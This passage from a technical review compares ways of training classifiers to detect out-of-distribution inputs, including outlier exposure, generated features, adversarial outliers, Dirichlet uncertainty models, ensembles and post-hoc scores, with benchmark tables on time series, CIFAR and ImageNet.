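In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) use 158 datasets of time series, such as heart recordings and motion-sensor readings. The datasets come from two public archives, UCR for series with one channel and UEA for series with several. Each dataset serves in turn as the in-domain data, and the others provide the OOD inputs. This is a stricter rule than only requiring the OOD inputs to come from separate classes.

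Every dataset has a type, such as electrocardiogram (ECG), audio or human activity. Datasets of the same type as the in-domain data count as near-OOD, and all others count as far-OOD. If the test uses near-OOD data, the outside training set can contain only far-OOD data, and vice versa.

If ECG200, a set of heartbeats, is the in-domain data, the six other ECG datasets in UCR form the near-OOD group. To measure near-OOD detection, developers train a network with outside examples such as food spectra and hand gestures, then test it on the six ECG datasets. To measure far-OOD detection, they train a new network with the six ECG datasets as the outside examples and test it on the spectra, gestures and other non-ECG datasets. They never train a network on any dataset from the group they test it on.

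Lunardi and colleagues fixed all loss weights at 1 rather than tuning them on the test outliers. They averaged the results over the OOD datasets for each in-domain dataset, then over all in-domain datasets, so a large dataset counts no more than a small one.

The HyperTF network turns each series into a unit-length feature vector and groups the vectors by class. Its loss on outside examples pushes their features away from the in-domain features, rather than making the class probabilities uniform. The OOD score is a form of Mahalanobis distance. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and lower is better. In the last column, training also blends in-domain and outside series with MixOE.

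| Archive and test outliers | No outside data | Outside data | Outside data and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| UCR, far-OOD | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| UEA, near-OOD | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| UEA, far-OOD | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

The outside data helped in three of the four cases, but by about one point at most. Detection became worse on UEA's far-OOD data, where the five largest types all improved slightly but the FPR95 for the remaining types rose from 1.32% to 5.55%. The outside set for this test is the small near-OOD group, which may provide little information about unusual types. MixOE more than made up for the loss, and Lunardi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the blended examples.

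The classification F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell, from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

Outlier Exposure did badly under this protocol. With the largest class probability as the score, it accepted 72.6% of near-OOD series on UCR and 76.1% on UEA, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for a plain classifier using the same score. Lunardi and colleagues didn't design this comparison to isolate the effect of the outside data, and both detectors are too weak to use, but the results give no evidence that Outlier Exposure with remote examples helps on nearby ones.

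The protocol's preprocessing is also a weakness, because it can reveal which series are OOD. A network needs inputs of a fixed shape, so Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shorten every OOD series to the in-domain length and repeat channels if there are too few. If the in-domain data have six channels, a two-channel series becomes three copies of each channel. A network can learn from the outside training set that repeated channels mean OOD, then use the same cue on the test set.

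### Photographs and generated features on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues used OpenOOD v1.5 to test about 40 methods, including Outlier Exposure, which uses real photographs, and VOS, which uses generated feature vectors. For the three smaller benchmarks, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method, usually for 100 epochs, and averaged three runs. ImageNet-200 uses 200 ImageNet classes as in-domain data and the other 800 as its outside training set.

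Each cell in the table gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and classification accuracy, in percent. The plain network appears twice, once with Outlier Exposure's usual score and once with the energy, which VOS bases its loss on.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, largest probability | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 83.3 / 90.1 / 86.4 |
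| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 81.4 / 76.8 | 84.8 / 89.0 / 85.8 |
| Plain, energy | 87.6 / 91.2 / 95.1 | 80.9 / 79.8 / 77.3 | 82.5 / 90.9 / 86.4 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 / 94.3 | 80.9 / 81.3 / 77.2 | 82.5 / 91.0 / 86.2 |

Real photographs clearly helped on the two CIFAR benchmarks, especially with near-OOD images. The generated features used by VOS made almost no difference. Compared with a plain network scored by energy, VOS improved near-OOD detection by at most 0.1 points, and its only sizeable gain was 1.6 points on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images. By contrast, in the GCOS paper, VOS improved the AUROC on dog breeds by almost 11 points.

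Zhang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's near-OOD success on CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 88.3%, to the similarity between the outside training set and the Tiny ImageNet test images. That figure is an average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so it could come from 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet and only 77% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that Outlier Exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images.

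The ImageNet-200 results support this caution. The outside and in-domain images come from the same collection, so a network can't separate them by their source. Near-OOD detection improved by only 1.5 points, and far-OOD detection fell by 1.1 points. But the benchmark also uses different test sets, so the shared source may not fully explain these results.

Some methods did nearly as well without outside examples. On CIFAR-10, a network also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7%. LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training, reached 92.3% on near-OOD images and 96.7% on far-OOD images, the latter slightly better than Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the network trained to predict rotations reached only 76.4% on near-OOD images, lower than the plain network.

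On ImageNet-200, training on blends of in-domain images raised the plain network's near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points, about half as much as Outlier Exposure did. It also improved far-OOD detection by 0.7 points and accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas Outlier Exposure lowered both.

NPOS, the other method with generated features, had mixed results on ImageNet-200. Its far-OOD AUROC was 94.5%, well above the plain network's 90.1%, but its near-OOD AUROC was only 79.4%. Part of the far-OOD gain may come from using a different score, since a plain network scored by the distance to the nearest training features reached 93.2%.

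These results don't isolate the effect of the source of the outside examples, because each method also has its own loss. The four methods that train with real outliers all used the same 597 classes as the outside set for CIFAR-100, but their near-OOD AUROCs were 88.3% for Outlier Exposure, 81.0% for MixOE, 78.0% for the clustering method from the SCOOD paper and 77.1% for a method that trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers. The last two did worse than the plain network. The 11-point gap between the best and worst of these methods, despite their identical outside data, is larger than the gap between Outlier Exposure and VOS.

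There is no side-by-side comparison of the sources on the full thousand-class ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues could hardly find outside images that didn't overlap with the test classes, and VOS and NPOS needed more computing power than the team had. None of the methods they tested uses adversarial examples as outside data. They plan a second version that also covers object detection, image segmentation and text.

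### Adversarial examples against held-out digits

*A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison between adversarial and real outside examples. It describes a classifier for factory inspection that learns new types of product defects as they appear. A detector picks out products with unfamiliar defects, a separate inspection station labels them, and the classifier trains on the new labels. The detector needs outside examples in training, before anyone knows what future defects will look like.

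Sun and colleagues compared two sources of out-of-distribution training data on MNIST, with the digits 0 and 1 as the in-domain data. They trained one detector using PGD-altered images and another using the held-out digits 8 and 9, then tested both on the digits 2 and 3.

The detector trained on adversarial examples easily separated them from the in-domain digits but failed on the 2s and 3s. The adversarial examples didn't resemble new digits, so learning to recognise them was little help in detecting new digits. The detector trained with 8s and 9s also separated 2s and 3s from the in-domain data. In a related test, again with 8s and 9s as the outside digits, it detected 84.3% of the 2s and 3s, 86.9% of the 4s and 5s, and 80.4% of the 6s and 7s.

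Sun and colleagues conclude that outside examples should resemble the new classes that will appear in use. They argue that adversarial training prepares a detector for disturbed images, not for new patterns. They recommend that manufacturers leave one known defect type out of the classifier and use it as the outside set. When they did this for scans of wood, with large dents as the outside examples, the detector found 62% of samples with a rough texture and 71% of those with long cracks. They didn't try adversarial examples on the wood scans.

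The digit experiment is weak evidence for a general ranking. It has only two in-domain classes and one kind of attack, and Sun and colleagues show the result as histograms of scores, without a detection rate for the adversarial detector. The real outside set also had an advantage because the digits 8 and 9 come from the same collection as the test digits, with the same image format and style of writing. A dataset of photographs, for example, might have done no better than the adversarial examples.

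The threshold may also have contributed to the failure. Sun and colleagues' method sets the threshold so that the detector rejects a chosen share of the outside training set, such as 80%. If the adversarial examples get far more extreme scores than any digit, the detector accepts most unfamiliar digits. A threshold based on the in-domain digits might have rejected more of them. The method also tunes the loss weights partly on test data.

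The finding agrees with Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-10 experiment, in which adding adversarial images to a real outside dataset hardly improved detection of natural OOD images.

### Changing only the source

A direct comparison of the three sources would keep the network, the loss, the in-domain data and the number of outside examples the same, and change only the source of the outside examples. Sun and colleagues did this for adversarial and real examples. Mirzaei and colleagues did it for noise, photographs, blends and generated images, but without an outside set made of altered in-domain images. OpenOOD covers photographs and generated features, but with different losses. None of these comparisons includes all three sources.

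Using the same loss weight for every source could put one of them at a disadvantage. Malinin and Gales, for example, gave adversarial images three times the weight of a real outside dataset. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to tune the weight separately for each source, using validation outliers that don't resemble any one source more than the others.

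## Does this training teach a classifier what it does not know, and at what cost?

A fair comparison could show which source of outside examples works best, but even the best source may only teach a classifier to recognise similar examples. The training objective does not require it to recognise other kinds of unfamiliar input, and a network can meet that objective by using easy cues that all the outside examples share.

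Li and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, whereas OOD detection needs the probability that an input comes from another distribution. For example, a small network they trained on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Another network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the in-domain images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

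Outside examples of dogs would force the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, but perhaps little else. Li and colleagues tested a related point on networks trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they kept only the feature directions that best separated it from the in-domain images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for unfamiliar ImageNet classes made the same network worse at detecting textures, plants and animals. These networks had not been trained on outliers, so the experiment doesn't measure Outlier Exposure directly, but an outside training set probably carries the same risk because it also favours features that suit one kind of OOD input.

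Training on outside data comes closer to answering the right question than ordinary training does. With equal loss weights, the in-domain share w(x) is the probability that an input comes from the in-domain data rather than the outside set, and the ideal classifier's confidence depends on w(x). Li and colleagues want this kind of probability, but it holds only for the outside set that the developers chose.

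### Lower accuracy under changed conditions

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. They used the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD v1.5 as the outside set and averaged three training runs. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the six test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST. Li and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits differ too much from photographs for the learned features to help.

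They then tested both networks on images that show the known classes but look different, a change called covariate shift. Two of the test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain photographs from other sources. The third, CIFAR-10-C, contains CIFAR-10's test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and snow. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy on these sets by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues used the same outside set and found a loss of only half a point on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so testing on ordinary images alone can miss most of the loss in accuracy.

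Both effects can come from the same learned behaviour. A wolf and a blurred dog both differ from the dogs in the training set. If the network learns to lower its confidence whenever an image differs in style from the in-domain data, it will detect more wolves as out-of-distribution but also become uncertain about blurred dogs.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In the ideal formula, the uniform part adds the same probability to every class, so the right class still ranks first, but its lead shrinks as the in-domain share falls. With ten classes and an in-domain share of 95%, a clear image gets 95.5% for the right class and 0.5% for each other class, a gap of 5.3 between the logits. With an in-domain share of 5%, the probabilities are 14.5% and 9.5%, and the gap is only 0.4. An error of half a unit in one logit could then change the predicted class.

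The choice of outside set may have made the drop in accuracy larger. The 597 outside classes come from ImageNet, as do STL-10's photographs and most of CINIC-10's. All these ImageNet images have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size. A network that learns to associate traces of shrinking with outside images would also become uncertain about a shrunken ImageNet cat. This can't fully explain the drop on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of altered CIFAR images. Li and colleagues report the drop for only one architecture, one outside set and one loss weight, so its size may differ with other choices.

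How much the loss matters depends on how the classifier is used. A system that passes uncertain images to a person may avoid many of the extra errors, but it will pass on more images it could have classified. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a correct answer for a noisy image or a scan from another hospital than a warning that the image looks different.

### When outside data improve accuracy

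The same uniform target can also make a classifier more accurate. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) introduced OAT, which fills half of each training batch with outside images. If most of the deer in a small training set stand on grass, a network may learn to predict "deer" from grass alone. Outside pictures of grass with a uniform target teach it that grass is not evidence for any class.

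Their theoretical model has one feature that depends strongly on the class and many weaker ones that also occur in the outside data. They prove that adversarial training on the outside data reduces the weights of the shared features faster than the weight of the strong one. The next table shows OAT's accuracy with ordinary training on three outside sets, in percent and averaged over five runs.

| In-domain training images | No outside data | House numbers | Simpsons characters | 80 Million Tiny Images |
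|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | 65.44 | 68.56 | 70.08 | 72.49 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 94.46 | 94.45 | 94.43 | 95.20 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | 24.41 | 24.82 | 27.04 | 26.13 |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 74.87 | 75.65 | 76.03 | 76.30 |

Outside data helped most when CIFAR-10 training images were scarce. With the full CIFAR-10 set, two of the three outside sets made no difference. An unsuitable outside set can also lower accuracy. With 100 training images from ten ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 42.2% when the other 990 classes were the outside set, but fell to 36.2% with pictures of objects without backgrounds. Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict an outside set's effect before training.

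OAT, whose objective has been described as practically identical to RATIO's, also improved accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 56.8% under a 100-step PGD attack, but only from 48.3% to 50.0% under a stronger combination of attacks.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because OAT's accuracy tests use images from the same distribution as the training data. With few training images, a network picks up many accidental cues, and removing them helps. Under blur or noise, however, the strongest features may disappear, leaving only the weaker features that outside images share. Training the network to ignore those features would then reduce accuracy. The outside sets also differ. The 80 Million Tiny Images collection is the source of CIFAR's images, so a network can't separate the two by style. Neither paper tests both situations with the same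 networks, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### What labels can't reveal about ignorance

Another objection to Dirichlet models concerns what their uncertainty means. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that labels are random draws from the class probabilities, so a network can estimate those probabilities with enough labels. To learn a distribution over the probabilities in the same way, it would need random draws of the probabilities, which can't exist because the true probabilities for an input are fixed. The spread of the distribution represents the network's uncertainty about those probabilities, and no label indicates how large it should be.

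In their example, a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Starting from a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (8, 4), which leaves considerable doubt about the true probability. Some Dirichlet models minimise the ordinary loss averaged over the predicted distribution. With the logarithmic loss, this average is 0.655 for the Bayesian answer but 0.611 for a distribution concentrated entirely at 70%. Training therefore favours complete certainty, regardless of the number of tosses. An extra loss term can keep the distribution close to a prior, but its weight then affects how uncertain the network appears.

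Prior Networks avoid this collapse because developers set the target precision themselves. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show what follows from that choice. They prove that several Dirichlet losses, including the in-domain part of the reverse KL loss, have the same ideal solution:

$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + \nu\, P_{\text{in}}(c \mid x)$$

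Here ν is a constant that developers choose, such as 100 in the earlier examples. The formula doesn't include the number of training images, so a class with five training images has the same target precision as one with 5,000, and the uncertainty never shrinks to zero even with unlimited data. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that the learned uncertainty doesn't match a reference distribution.

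Outside examples add information, but not about how much the network has learned. A Prior Network's mutual information for an input can change when developers raise the loss weight or replace the outside set, even if the in-domain data stay the same. The quantity called distributional uncertainty therefore depends on where the input lies relative to two training sets and on the developers' settings.

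A defender of Prior Networks can reply that this behaviour is deliberate, and that a system that rejects inputs only needs OOD inputs to score higher than in-domain ones, not a calibrated measure of ignorance. Shen and colleagues' findings partly support this reply. They interpret these models as OOD detectors and conclude that they can work well in practice despite their poor estimates of uncertainty.

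The defence is weaker when developers use the uncertainty to decide which data to collect. A rare class with five training images may need more examples, but its target precision does not reflect this. To address this problem, Shen and colleagues train several networks on resampled versions of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This takes more computation.

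### What in-domain data can't determine

A detector that works for every kind of OOD input may be impossible without further assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) develop a theory that Fang and co-authors began in 2022. They ask whether a detector trained only on in-domain data can come close to the best possible detector for every OOD distribution under consideration. They prove that it can't in some settings and identify conditions under which it can.

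In-domain data alone may not be enough to decide which inputs to reject, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the in-domain data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD inputs follow either N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1). For N(3, 1), the best rule accepts everything below 1.5, and its false-rejection and false-acceptance rates add up to 13.4%. For N(−3, 1), the best rule accepts everything above −1.5. The in-domain data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the rules. The best symmetric compromise accepts inputs between −1.73 and 1.73, and its two error rates add up to 18.6% in either case. More in-domain data would never close this gap, but outside examples from the correct side would.

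The conflict disappears if the in-domain and OOD inputs never overlap, because then a tight boundary around the in-domain data works in both cases. Fang and Li note that the conditions behind some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary. They show that in several settings where OOD detection is not uniformly learnable, it is still non-uniformly learnable, and they give learning algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable.

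### Ensembles

An ensemble needs no outside data. Developers train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. Ulmer and colleagues say ensembles are often the most robust of the methods that combine several predictions. Malinin and Gales's ensemble clearly outperformed their Prior Network on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

An ensemble requires training and running several networks, which are not guaranteed to disagree on an unfamiliar input. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate this with petal measurements from three species of iris. For a point roughly equally far from all three, most of the 50 networks gave the same two species the highest probabilities, though with some uncertainty. A single Dirichlet network gave an almost flat distribution.

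More in-domain data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about its weights, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection fell towards the level of a single network. This may affect full ensembles less, because even unlimited in-domain data needn't determine how a flexible network behaves on inputs outside that domain.

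### Density-based models

Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimate how common an image's features are within each class. An encoder network first turns the image into a feature vector z. A separate normalising flow for each class then estimates the density of z, and the concentration parameters are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class k. With 5,000 images and a density of 0.02, the parameter is 101. Far from the training features, the density should approach zero, so every parameter returns to 1 and the Dirichlet becomes flat without any outside examples.

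This only works if OOD images have unusual features. If the encoder gives dogs the same features as cats, the density is high for both. Ulmer and colleagues rate Posterior Networks and a later version as the best Dirichlet models for image classification, but caution that the models are hard to compare because their evaluations differ. Training the flows takes extra computation. Shen and colleagues show that the Posterior Network loss is equivalent to the reverse KL loss without outside examples. The ideal precision therefore depends on a setting again, even though the formula includes the number of images.

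A less accurate density model can be a better OOD detector. Li and colleagues show this with in-domain data from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1). The true in-domain density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 92.1% because it assigns lower density to inputs further right. This advantage depends on knowing where the OOD inputs are, because the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9% if they came from N(−2, 1) instead.

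### Scores computed on a trained classifier

Developers can also avoid any loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged and computing a better OOD score from its logits or features. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes its score from the difference between an image's features and the average features for its predicted class. It separates the parts of this difference that raise the logits from those that lower them, and combines both with the energy.

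With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC over six OOD sets was 89.9% for GAFD-CC, 79.8% for the energy score and 74.1% for the largest probability. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images, GAFD-CC accepted 39.7% of OOD images. Results also depend heavily on the test set. The ViM score had an AUROC of 96.8% on textures but 81.1% on a set of scenes, where the energy score had 86.5%.

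These scores can't recover differences that the network never learned. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier direct access to both in-domain and OOD features. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, its error was more than 5% when separating ImageNet images from images of unfamiliar ImageNet classes.

Detection improved sharply for models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Such pretraining complicates the claim that a method uses no outside data, because the unfamiliar test images also come from ImageNet-21K, and the model may already have learned about the classes it later has to reject.

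### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues don't offer a complete replacement, but they advise developers to decide whether they want a classifier that copes with changed conditions or one that detects them. They also call for methods that directly estimate whether an input comes from another distribution, which still requires assuming something about what that distribution contains. Zou and colleagues prefer scores on trained classifiers because methods like Outlier Exposure depend on how representative their outside data are.

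Work on Dirichlet models has continued despite the theoretical criticism. Pandey and colleagues cite all three critical papers in their December 2025 work on evidential networks, and Sournac and colleagues proposed another Dirichlet method in 2026. Researchers have also continued to study outside training sets and have generated new outliers for photographs and street scenes. But in 2026, Lunardi and colleagues ran stricter tests on time series and found little benefit from outside data alone.
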